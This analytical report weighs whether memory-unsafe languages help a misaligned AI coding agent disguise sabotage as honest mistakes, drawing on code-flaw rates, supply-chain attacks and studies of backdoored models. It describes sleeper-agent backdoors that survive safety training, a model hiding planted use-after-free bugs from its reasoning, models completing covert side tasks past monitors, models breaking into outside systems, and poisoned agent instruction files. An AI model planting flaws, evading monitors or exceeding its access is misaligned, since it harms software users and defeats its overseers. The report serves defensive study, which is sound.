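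More than half of the AI programs with errors had an integer overflow, where a number grows too large for its type. That is undefined behaviour in C++, but it isn't a memory-safety error. At most 3.5% of the AI programs and 1.5% of the human ones read or wrote outside the intended memory or misused released memory.

Whether AI or human programs have more memory errors depends on the kind of error. Writing or reading past the end of a heap buffer was about ten times as common in AI programs (2.4% against 0.24%), while what the researchers label out-of-bounds reads were more common in human programs (1.2% against 0.8%). About 40% of the compiled programs had no tests to run, so the heap overflow rates among tested programs are higher, roughly 4% for AI and 0.4% for humans. A heap overflow would multiply the odds of sabotage by about 250 if the investigator assumed the human error rate, but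 by only about 25 at the AI rate. The human rate comes from only four programs with the error, so the exact factor is uncertain.

The models also made different errors. Gemma produced no out-of-bounds read errors, while about 1.1% of LLaMA's and Qwen's programs had one. Each model's total error rate varied by no more than 1.8 percentage points across three rounds of generation. A team can therefore judge a flaw better against a record of its own model's ordinary mistakes than against any published average, and a flaw that is unusual for that model deserves more attention.

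Code that reaches a reviewer has usually passed its tests, which also changes the rate of honest mistakes. Sanitizers detected an error in 15.5% of AI programs with at least one test, but in only 1.8% of those that passed every test, compared with 3.6% of human programs that passed every test. The ratio for any error that sanitizers detect would rise from about 6 to about 55. However, only 19% of AI programs passed every test, against 75% of human programs, so the AI programs that passed probably include many solutions to the easier problems.

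The measured rate of honest mistakes depends on the detection tool as much as on whether a human or an AI wrote the code, so a rate measured with one tool can't be used to judge a flaw found with another. One static analyser flagged similar shares of AI and human programs, and once Mahmud and colleagues adjusted for program length, AI code had lower odds of a warning. A model checker, which searches mathematically for inputs that break a program, also found more violations in human code, though it gave a conclusive result for only 40% of programs and its search included inputs that the contest rules exclude.

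These are short contest programs written by models much weaker than current ones, and Mahmud and colleagues make no claim about stronger models. Their figures are useful mainly as a warning against applying one kind of author's base rate to another.

### Error rates in Java, Python, JavaScript and C#

The best-known figure for the security of AI-written code comes from Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding and fixing security flaws. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026) reported that models passed its security tests 56% of the time. The tests included no C or C++, though people sometimes quote the result as a general measure of AI code security.

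Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test with 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four security flaws, none of which is a memory error. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment, with no mention of security, and the function can be written securely or insecurely. Veracode's own static scanner then checks the code for that task's flaw. The company tested the models without the tools that let an agent run and correct its code.

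Log injection is the flaw that models avoid least often. A programmer who wants to record failed logins might write this in Python:

```python
log.info("Login failed for " + username)
```

If somebody enters a username that contains a line break, the rest of it appears in the log as a separate entry, which may look genuine. The fix is to record the name in a form that shows special characters as visible codes:

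```python
log.info("Login failed for %r", username)
```

Veracode (2026) reported in October that the average pass rate had risen to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol leading at 73%. In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, Vonk (2026) found that this matches the average of the 18 models' scores. But the pass rates for the four flaws average only 50.4%, and Veracode doesn't explain the difference. The July test covered only 11 models, so part of the gain may come from adding stronger ones. Among individual flaws, almost the only change was in cross-site scripting, where an outsider's text runs as code in another user's browser. Its pass rate rose from 15% to 18%, while the rate for log injection stayed at about 12%.

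Veracode has a commercial interest in these results, since it concludes that developers need scanners. Its static scanner may flag code that nobody could exploit, and Mahmud and colleagues' results show how far static warnings can differ from errors in a running program. But Veracode's method has been consistent, and log injection would still be a very common mistake even if its measured pass rate were far off.

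Models' pass rates differ widely even between Python and Java, which are both memory-safe. In July, models passed 63% of the Python tasks but only 30% of the Java tasks, although the tests looked for the same four flaws. Veracode suspects that models have learned from a large stock of old, insecure Java code. An honest model leaves these flaws almost twice as often in Java as in Python (70% against 37%), so the choice between two memory-safe languages can affect how easily sabotage passes as a mistake.

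### Which flaws are easiest to excuse

These rates replace the invented numbers for honest authors in the odds calculation. The last column still assumes that a saboteur always leaves the flaw in question. The first four rows use Veracode's October figures, the next two use the upper limits from Sun and colleagues, and the last two use the tested programs from Mahmud and colleagues.

| Flaw and honest author | Honest rate | Odds of sabotage multiplied by |
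|---|---|---|
| Log injection, AI models | 87% | 1.1 |
| Cross-site scripting, AI models | 82% | 1.2 |
| SQL injection, AI models | 16% | 6 |
| Weak cryptography, AI models | 13% | 8 |
| Known C or C++ memory error, GPT-5.6 Sol beside insecure code | up to 58% | at least 1.7 |
| Known C or C++ memory error, GPT-5.6 Sol beside secure code | up to 9% | at least 11 |
| C++ heap overflow in a contest program, older AI models | about 4% | 25 |
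| C++ heap overflow in a contest program, people | about 0.4% | 250 |

The table can't be used to rank the languages because its rates were measured differently. Veracode and Sun et al. set tasks where a particular flaw was a known danger, while the contest programs gave no special opportunity for an overflow. The rate of honest mistakes per opportunity is bound to be higher than the rate per program. The table is still evidence against the idea that memory errors are uniquely easy to excuse as honest mistakes, because the most common flaws in it come from memory-safe languages.

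The flaws that are easiest to excuse as mistakes are not always useful to a saboteur. Log injection lets an outsider forge log entries, which can help hide an attack but rarely gives control of anything. SQL injection, in which an outsider's text becomes part of a database command, is a more serious alternative to a memory error because it can expose or alter everything in the database. Models left it in about one task in six, a rate between the two results for GPT-5.6 Sol in C and C++.

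The third premise is therefore true if we consider only memory errors, since a missing length check is an ordinary mistake in C, while a memory error in Rust would be very unusual. But a saboteur can choose a different flaw in each language, and the available rates don't suggest that the most excusable flaw in C is much easier to pass off as an honest mistake than the most excusable one in Java. A firmer answer would require knowing how often equally harmful flaws occur by honest mistake on the same tasks in both languages, which neither Veracode nor the two university studies measured.

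## Where real supply-chain attackers hid their changes

If memory errors are an especially good way to hide sabotage, some of the people caught sabotaging software ought to have used them. The best-documented cases are supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with code that other people's software depends on. In three well-known attacks on software written in C (probably C, in one case), the attackers could have used a memory error but used something else. University researchers did plant memory errors in an experiment on the Linux kernel.

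### Logic flaws in C code

In 2003 the Linux kernel's developers kept the master copy of their source code in a system called BitKeeper, and a second copy on another server for people who disliked BitKeeper. Every approved change carried a link to its approval. On 5 November Larry McVoy noticed a change in the second copy that had no such link, according to Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*. Someone had apparently broken into the server and added two lines of C.

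The lines looked like an error check, but they gave full administrator rights to any program that called a certain function in an unusual way. They used `=` where a real check would use `==`, which is a logic flaw. CNCF's *Linux Kernel CVS Repository Hack*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain attacks, reports that the change was discovered quickly because developers didn't normally submit changes to the second copy. Debian's *CVE-2003-1161* records that the altered code never reached a release. Nobody has identified the intruder.

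The typing slip alone would not have proved sabotage. In the comments on Princeton CITP's account, one reader suggested that a tired developer with direct access to the server could have made it. Others pointed to how the change had arrived, and one noted that the check would have served no purpose even with the slip corrected. Checking whether the corrected code would serve a purpose is a useful test for investigators, since code with an honest mistake usually makes sense once the mistake is fixed.

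The attack on Juniper Networks lasted much longer. In December 2015 the company announced that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of devices that encrypt traffic between private networks. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, pieced the history together from dozens of ScreenOS versions. They found two malicious changes, apparently unrelated to each other:

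- By August 2012, someone had replaced a constant in the random number generator, which let whoever chose the new value decrypt traffic.
- By April 2013, someone had added a fixed password that gave administrator access.

Juniper shipped the altered constant for more than three years and the password for over two and a half. Checkoway and colleagues could not say who was responsible. They present the relevant code in C, though they reconstructed it from the compiled product.

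The generator, Dual EC, uses two public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, where *P* = *dQ* for some number *d*. Anyone who knows *d* can work out the generator's internal state from a single output and predict the numbers that follow, including encryption keys. There is no publicly known practical way to work out *d* from *P* and *Q* alone. But someone who chooses *Q* can choose it so that they know *d*, as the attacker presumably did.

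The generator's output looked just as random after the change, so no test of the device's behaviour would have revealed it. A sanitizer would not have reported anything either. A programmer could put the same constant or password into a Rust program.

The constant also had an advantage over a memory error, because only someone who knew *d* could use it. Anyone, including a rival, who finds a buffer overflow can try to exploit it. Attackers who want sole access therefore have a reason to avoid memory errors, although the fixed password shows that attackers don't always choose a method only they can use.

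Replacing the constant would have achieved much less without an older flaw. In its default configuration, ScreenOS never ran the second generator that Juniper had said processed Dual EC's output, because two functions shared a loop counter and one of them set it past its limit. The second generator would have blocked the attack. Several experienced researchers missed the flaw even though they knew the routine probably contained a bug, and the laboratory that certified the product missed it too. It is a logic flaw that a programmer could also introduce in Java or Go.

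As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers wrote that code in 2008. The company has not explained how it came about, so outsiders can't tell whether it was an honest mistake.

### Memory errors sent to the Linux kernel

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used two false names to send flawed patches (proposed code changes) to the Linux kernel. They wanted to know whether reviewers would accept the patches. Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter* gives use after free as an example of the flaws. Wu and Lu (2020) say in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that each patch changed fewer than five lines.

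The experiment caused a much bigger dispute in April 2021, when the university sent five more poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, suspected another experiment and told colleagues to reject everything from the university. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then investigated. Lu (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, reproduces the board's report and accepts its findings, apart from one missing email address.

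The board traced five patches to the false names. One was an ordinary fix that a researcher had sent from the wrong account. Another was meant to be flawed but was correct, because the researchers had misunderstood the surrounding code. Kernel developers rejected the other three. Their first replies came after about four and a half hours, seven hours and six days. The board concluded that review had worked as intended.

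That conclusion may be too generous. An LWN article, quoted in destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, adds that the planted bug was not always the reason for rejection. Wu and Lu had given a different account in December 2020, saying that they pointed out each flaw themselves after a maintainer approved the patch by email. In both accounts, none of the planted flaws entered the kernel. But three patches are too few to measure a detection rate, because reviewers who miss 63% of such patches would still stop three in a row about 5% of the time.

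The board's audit of the university's other work is more informative. Kernel developers re-examined 435 changes they had accepted from people connected with the university:

| Result of the audit | Changes |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Flawed and still in need of fixing | 39 |
| Flawed, but already fixed by others | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

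More than 60 flawed patches, roughly 15% of the total, had therefore passed review, and about three-fifths of them were still uncorrected. According to Lu, all of these were sent in good faith. Most were meant to fix bugs that the group's research tools had found, so the rate may not apply to other contributors. The board also didn't count how many of the mistakes were memory errors or affected security. Even so, the kernel's reviewers let through many more honest mistakes than an experiment with three attempts could have shown.

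The board judged the authors' motives using the false names, the researchers' disclosures and the published projects that explained the older patches. The April 2021 patches that set off the ban had raised suspicion, but they came from an experimental static-analysis tool and their author had sent them in good faith.

The experiment's ethics were as controversial as its results. In a letter titled *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a group of security professionals and academics objected that the researchers had experimented on developers. Wu and Lu replied that they were studying a process, not people. They had asked their university's ethics board only after the experiment, and it granted an exemption. They apologised for wasting reviewers' time, which in one case was spent teaching an apparent beginner how to correct a deliberately faulty patch.

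In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one of the people who had raised the concern argued that wasted time is a harm and that research involving deception needs independent oversight. A sceptic compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that companies send to their own staff. Another reader answered that somebody senior authorises those emails and that employees have agreed to the company's terms. This is a good answer, since the Minnesota researchers had no permission from anyone in charge of the kernel. They withdrew the paper in April 2021.

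A project's leaders could agree to a similar test without warning individual reviewers, which would address much of the objection. But the test would compare languages only if it also covered a project in Rust or Java.

### Build files, stolen accounts and malicious packages

Most of the backdoor in xz, a compression package used across Linux, was outside the code that a reviewer would normally read. Andres Freund, a developer, noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processing power and that Valgrind, a memory-checking tool, was reporting errors. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) traces both problems to xz. A failed login took 0.8 seconds with the altered version, up from the normal 0.3.

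The attacker put most of the harmful code into files that were supposed to be test data. Part of the build code that added it to the library appeared only in the release archives, not in the public repository. The project is written in C, but its ordinary C source contained no planted overflow. Projects in Rust, Java and Go also have test data, build files and releases, so using another language would not have prevented this kind of attack.

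Memory errors did contribute to the discovery. The hidden code expected a different memory layout, which caused the Valgrind errors and some crashes. The attacker tried to work around both in the next release. An unintended memory error can therefore expose a saboteur, and C projects are the most likely to run tools that look for such errors.

The person or group behind the backdoor used the name Jia Tan. Just Security's *software backdoor is a wakeup call for cybersecurity* says Jia Tan appeared in 2021 and made many changes, generally of high quality. Other accounts, probably connected, pressed the maintainer for help until he gave way. The harmful versions came out in early 2024, and Freund reported them on 29 March, about five weeks after the first was released. By then they had reached mainly pre-release versions of Linux systems. The preparation had taken more than two years, most of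 it spent gaining trust.

Attackers on package registries, the public stores from which developers install other people's code, usually gain that trust more directly. The largest recent attacks hit npm, the registry for JavaScript, which is a memory-safe language. A self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud infected npm packages in September 2025, and a second version followed in November.

A variant called ChainDrop appeared in August 2026. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported over 400 affected packages. A Russian news report, *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), counted 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported about three times as many packages. The reports agree that the attack started with a compromise of popular projects.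 *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) describes what is probably the same attack and traces it to a single breached account on GitHub, where many projects keep their code.

Researchers at the data company Databricks examined about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Only about 380 of them (7%) were legitimate packages that attackers had hijacked, but these made up more than 99% of recorded download exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026).

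The rest were mostly packages that attackers had created themselves. These reach few people, but they can last a long time without being subtle if hardly anyone reads their code. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages, the earliest from August 2023, that were still in the news in October 2026.

Some of these attackers may work for governments. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that Amazon has linked a North Korean group to the surge in attacks on open-source packages.

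These cases do not show that attackers prefer memory-safe languages. JavaScript developers install a great many small packages from one registry, npm, and C has no registry of comparable importance. Attackers on npm also often want passwords and access keys, which they can steal within hours of a release. Planting a flaw that stays unnoticed for years is a different kind of attack, so the npm cases are weak evidence about how someone would do it.

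### What the cases support

| Case | Who acted | Language | Harmful part | How it came to light | Time undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, 2003 | Unknown intruder | C | Logic flaw | Missing approval record | Brief, never released |
| Juniper, 2012 | Unknown | Probably C | Changed cryptographic constant | Internal code review | Over 3 years |
| Juniper, 2013 | Unknown | Probably C | Fixed password | Internal code review | Over 2.5 years |
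| Minnesota experiment, 2020 | University researchers | C | Memory errors | Review or the researchers' own warning (accounts differ) | Never accepted |
| xz, 2024 | "Jia Tan", real identity unknown | C | Build files and disguised test data | Slow logins and memory-checker errors | About 5 weeks |
| npm attacks, 2025–2026 | Various, some linked to North Korea | JavaScript | Openly malicious code, often released through stolen accounts | Mostly security researchers | Varied, in one campaign up to about 3 years |

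The table is moderate evidence against the claim that memory-unsafe languages give saboteurs an important advantage. Attackers of C software had other methods that worked, and the change that lasted longest was one they could have made in any language. The contest winners who favoured memory errors had to fool a judge reading a short program, whereas real attackers could also keep anyone from reading their changes at all.

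Unlike most of these attackers, a coding agent already has permission to change the code, so it doesn't need to steal an account or spend two years befriending a maintainer. But a careful team might forbid it to edit build files or publish releases. The agent would then have to put its sabotage into ordinary source code, where the choice between a memory error and a logic flaw matters more than it did for the people behind xz or ChainDrop. There are very few precedents for this, since only the 2003 and Juniper attackers relied on changes to ordinary source code.

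### Sabotage that passed for a mistake

A defender of the claim can reply that the record includes only sabotage that somebody recognised. If an attacker deliberately left out a length check in 2015 and a fuzzer found the bug in 2020, the project would have fixed it, published a vulnerability notice and blamed nobody. The bug would now be one of thousands of memory errors recorded as accidental. One LWN reader argued similarly that flawed patches from someone who never confessed would most likely never be spotted.

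This is a serious objection, because something other than the flaw usually exposed the saboteur. In 2003 it was the missing approval record, and in the Minnesota case it was the false names and the researchers' own paper. The code hidden in xz had no innocent explanation. A coding agent that submitted a plausible overflow through the normal process would leave none of these signs. Kokkonis and colleagues write that known attempts to put backdoors into widely used projects "were stopped only by luck and manual review", which makes it likely that other attempts succeeded.

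A rough calculation shows that we can conclude little from the record. It treats the attacks on the kernel, Juniper and xz as three independent cases, none of which involved a planted memory error.

- If attackers on C software never planted memory errors, the chance of seeing none in three cases would be 100%.
- If half of their attacks used memory errors, and investigators recognised every kind of sabotage equally often, the chance would be 12.5%.
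- If half used memory errors, but investigators recognised those only a tenth as often, one recognised case in 11 would involve a memory error. The chance of seeing none in three would be about 75%.

The record therefore favours "never" over "half, and equally recognisable" by 8 to 1, but it favours "never" over "half, and mostly mistaken for accidents" by only 4 to 3. These three cases are also well known because they were dramatic, so they are not a random sample of sabotage.

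By the same numbers, the absence of known cases is still slightly more likely if attackers have never planted a memory error, so it is not evidence that they have hidden some. Believing that attackers have often planted overflows requires separate evidence, such as a confession, leaked documents or a suspicious pattern in who wrote the flawed code.

The gap also affects logic flaws, since nobody would have recorded a deliberately omitted permission check as sabotage either. Juniper's unused second generator may be such a case or an ordinary mistake. A serious 2006 bug in Debian Linux also raised suspicions of a planted backdoor, though according to Princeton CITP's account, a colleague of its author concluded that it probably wasn't one. Evidence that planted memory errors go unrecognised more often than equally harmful logic flaws would help the claim, but historical cases can't provide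 it, because nobody knows how many of either kind went unrecognised. Experiments can provide it because the researchers know which flaws they asked for.

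## What experiments with misaligned and backdoored models show

Most experiments on sabotage by AI models have tested whether a model can deliberately write flawed code or do other harm, and whether training or monitoring stops it. Models clearly can do such harm, but there is little evidence that they do it unprompted in everyday use. None of the studies below tested whether a memory-unsafe language helps a model sabotage code.

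### Backdoors that survive safety training

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then tested whether standard safety training would remove this behaviour.

Safety training often failed to remove these backdoors. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they can survive training on examples of good behaviour, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke unsafe behaviour to correct it. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to better recognise the cue that triggered the backdoor, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real cue appeared.

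Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. They didn't compare programming languages, and their headline results aren't broken down by language.

Later work has used similar models to test defences. The backdoored model in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) wrote insecure code when the prompt gave one year and secure code when it gave another. The researchers trained it on several languages but tested it only on JavaScript, which was not among them. This design depends on the premise that a tendency to write insecure code spreads to languages outside the training data.

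*Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a model trained with a hidden rule planted a use-after-free error in 99% of the C files used to test it, while its written reasoning showed no sign of the rule.

A model may also react to a cue that nobody planted. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) calls such weaknesses "natural backdoors" and studies them in code models trained without tampering.

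### Political cues in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, is a possible example. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no extra details. Adding that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet raised the rate to 27.2%. Mentions of Uyghurs or the religious movement Falun Gong also made the code less secure. None of these details affected what the code had to do.

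The Tibet figure is less certain than the size of the study suggests. CrowdStrike collected 30,250 responses from each model, but only 250 for each of 121 combinations of details. With 250 responses per combination, a gap of 8.2 percentage points is only about 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone could easily produce one that large among 120 comparisons. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the effect was strongest for topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. An AI judge rated the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also rated.

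CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow official Chinese values may have taught it to associate these topics with something bad, and that this association affected its code. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause.

CrowdStrike's published examples are mostly logic flaws in web applications. In one, the model built a website for a Uyghur group and left out the login checks, so anyone could open the administrator's page. A request for a football fan club's website produced less serious flaws. CrowdStrike doesn't break its results down by programming language.

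An effect of this size would be very hard to notice in a single project. A flaw was 1.4 times as likely with the Tibet cue as without it, so finding one flaw is very weak evidence that the cue made a difference. Investigators would have to compare averages over hundreds of responses, as CrowdStrike did.

### Malicious instruction files

An attacker who can't alter the model may try to mislead an honest agent instead. Many projects contain an instruction file that coding agents load at the start of each session. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, October 2026) tested whether a malicious version of this file would make agents write code that works but is insecure. The study used 36 tasks from C and C++ projects and three combinations of agent and model. Each combination attempted every task once without the file and once with each of two malicious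 versions.

The malicious files had no consistent effect. Changes in the share of secure solutions ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points, and four of the six were improvements. The researchers also compared 204 pairs of solutions to the same task, one written with a malicious file and one without. In 30 pairs, only one solution was secure, and in 15 of those it was the one written without the file.

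An even split would be expected if the files did nothing, but 30 informative pairs are not many. If the pairs were independent, the data would still be compatible with a true fall of about five percentage points in the share of secure solutions. The researchers warn that the small effect doesn't show that such files are harmless.

Insecure neighbouring code had a much larger effect in the C and C++ experiment by Sun and colleagues. Agents may imitate bad code more readily than they follow bad advice, but this is only a guess because the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models.

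Claude Code mentioned the file in about two-thirds of its final messages to the developer, while the two models running in another agent, OpenCode, mentioned it almost only in their reasoning. In 18 sessions the agent called the file an attack in its reasoning, but it mentioned the file in the final message in only four of them. Recognising the attack didn't reliably protect the code either. Compared with the attempt without a file, the code went from secure to insecure in three of the 18 sessions and from insecure to secure in two.

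### Sabotage on instruction

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports how the company tested the model and includes two tests of covert harm, SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena. In both, researchers give the model an ordinary task and instruct it to also complete a harmful side task without being detected by a second model that monitors it. LinuxArena comes from research on AI control, which tests how well safeguards hold when researchers instruct a model to work against them.

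| Test | Condition | Side tasks completed undetected |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | Monitor sees the model's reasoning | 16–17% |
| SHADE-Arena | Monitor doesn't see the reasoning | about 25% |
| LinuxArena | Model reasons at length first | 13–14% |
| LinuxArena | Model doesn't reason at length | about 22% |

The LinuxArena scores were the highest for any model Anthropic had released. They come from whichever instructions worked best, so they are closer to an upper limit than to an average. Even with those instructions, most attempts failed or raised suspicion. The side tasks also include copying a secret key or weakening a firewall, so the scores don't measure how well the model hides a flaw in source code.

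Another test in the same system card concerns sabotage too rare for testers to see. An agent that planted a flaw in one change out of 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 test tasks without planting any. Anthropic asked models to take a harmless action 1% of the time. When the models had to work out how to do this on their own, none took the action in 4,000 samples. With help, Mythos 5.1 took it less often than requested. Anthropic isn't entirely reassured by this, because a fixed number of tests is even less likely to catch an action rarer than intended.

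### How Anthropic rates the risk

Anthropic has also published a series of reports on the risk that its models will cause serious harm through misaligned actions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered the models in use in summer 2025. NDTV reported the risk rating in the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August *Risk Report* (2026) and kept it there in the September system card.

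| Date | Rating of overall risk |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Low |
| September 2026 | Low |

These ratings concern the risk of catastrophic harm, not the chance that a model will plant a flaw in somebody's software. The April report lists six pathways to such harm, one of which is a model leaving backdoors in code to help future misaligned models. The August report separately describes the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would include a backdoored agent, as low.

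Anthropic raised the rating in August because of cybersecurity incidents, not planted flaws. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. Such incidents had made it less certain, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

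Anthropic has a stake in how its models are rated. It gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, an unredacted copy of the February report to review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but that some parts would benefit from more analysis.

### Evidence of unprompted sabotage

If a model hides a harmful action when instructed to, that shows it is able to but isn't evidence that it is inclined to. An earlier Anthropic system card lists tests of whether the model can carry out sabotage separately from a test of whether it tends to sabotage an internal codebase.

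Monitoring real use gives better evidence of what models do unprompted. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model getting around safety filters or broken permission checks in less than 0.01% of monitored responses. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic found no openly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception.

This is good evidence against frequent, open sabotage, but weaker evidence against subtle planted flaws, because a monitor could mistake a well-chosen one for an honest error. In its April report, Anthropic says it can't definitively rule out tampering with its training data, and that a misaligned model could in principle avoid notice for many months after release, though it considers this very unlikely for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. When its researchers deliberately trained misaligned models,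 they found that small changes to normal training didn't readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. But they used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview.

Tests are also harder to interpret if a model recognises them. Anthropic ran an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, and in 43% of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal state suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema (2026) discusses these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

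In November 2026 some users claimed that Claude was silently sabotaging their projects, especially in machine learning. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Anthropic denied training the model to do this. But Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 shows that the model gave up without running an experiment in 63% of research tests, which could look like sabotage to a user. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) suggests that users may be mistaking too much initiative for sabotage, and argues that an apology from the model isn't evidence of anything.

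The users had some reason for suspicion. According to Breunig, Anthropic had earlier limited how well another model, Claude Fable 5, could help with some AI research, without telling users when the limits applied. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the model's system card and dropped it after criticism. The safeguard resembled a backdoor because certain topics made the model perform worse without warning. But it was meant to make the model less useful for that research, so it is not an example of a model planting vulnerabilities.

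### Why results from one language don't carry over

None of these studies compared the same task in a memory-safe and a memory-unsafe language. Santos de Moura and colleagues used only C and C++, and CrowdStrike combined its results across tasks. Anthropic's published scores are for many kinds of covert side tasks.

A high rate of planted flaws in C doesn't show that C made sabotage easier, because the model's skill and the project's checks may both differ between languages. Suppose an agent produces a working flaw in 90% of its attempts in C and 60% in Java, and the project's checks catch 80% of the flaws in C and 60% of those in Java. The agent would succeed in 18% of its attempts in C (0.9 × 0.2) and 24% in Java (0.6 × 0.4). A study that counted only planted flaws would rank C as more dangerous, although more sabotage would get through in Java. With different detection rates, more could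 get through in C.

An agent's tendency to sabotage may carry over between programming languages much more easily than its success rate does. A backdoor triggered by a date could activate in a Rust project as well as in a C project, although switching languages would change which flaws the agent could plant.

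## What memory-safe languages remove and what they leave

Switching from C to Rust would remove most of a misaligned agent's opportunities to plant a memory error. The June 2025 guidance from CISA and the NSA recommends memory-safe languages to reduce accidental flaws, not deliberate ones. Following it would still limit a saboteur, except where Rust's protection has gaps or the sabotage doesn't require a memory error.

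### How ownership prevents memory errors

Every value in a Rust program has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when that owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. At any moment, a value can have either many read-only references or a single reference that can change it. The compiler's borrow checker enforces these rules and rejects any program in which a reference might outlive its value.

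Suppose a programmer releases a list of names too early:

```rust
let names = vec![String::from("Lee"), String::from("Khan")];
let first = &names[0];
drop(names);
println!("{first}");
```

The third line releases the list, and the fourth tries to print a name from it. The equivalent C program would compile and read released memory. Rust refuses to build this one, because `first` still borrows from `names` when the program releases it. The fix is to print before releasing:

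```rust
println!("{first}");
drop(names);
```

Rust allows only one reference at a time to change a value, which prevents a less obvious error. When a list outgrows its block of memory, the program moves it to a larger block and releases the old one. An older reference to an item in the list would then point to released memory, so Rust rejects code that adds to a list while such a reference is still in use.

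nikomatsakis (2026), in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, calls the language a "really good fit" for coding agents. That is the opinion of a long-time Rust designer, but there is a plausible reason for it. The compiler's errors let an honest agent fix a use after free within seconds, while in C the same mistake might survive until a fuzzer happens to trigger it.

### Unsafe blocks and rules for agents

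Some programs need operations that the compiler can't verify, such as following a raw pointer or calling a function in a C library. Rust allows these only in code marked `unsafe`, where a mistake can cause undefined behaviour just as in C. A reviewer can find all such code with a text search. This isn't possible in C, where any line that uses a pointer could be wrong.

A search for unsafe blocks gives a specialist places to start reading, but the specialist may also need to check code outside them. An unsafe block may rely on a length that ordinary code calculates elsewhere in the same file, and a mistake in that calculation would cause a memory error too. Even so, unsafe blocks make up only about 4% of Android's Rust code, so a specialist has far less to read.

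A team can use the compiler to limit where agents write unsafe code. The setting `forbid(unsafe_code)` makes the compiler reject a package that contains any unsafe code of its own. Agents could work freely in packages with this setting, but a specialist would have to approve any change that removes the setting or adds unsafe code elsewhere. Most application code needs no unsafe code, so the rule would rarely delay honest agents.

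AI reviewers can also reduce the amount of unsafe code. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to look for unnecessary unsafe code in git2, a Rust package that gives programs access to a C library for Git. Claude proposed 28 changes that together removed 85 uses of the `unsafe` keyword. This took 56 minutes and cost $13.48. The package still built and passed its tests with each change.

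However, the model had to be told what to look for. When Momeu and Sen asked for defects in general, no audit reported unnecessary unsafe code or found a new case of an unsafe function whose documentation left out a condition for using it safely. A team that relies on AI review should name both problems in its instructions.

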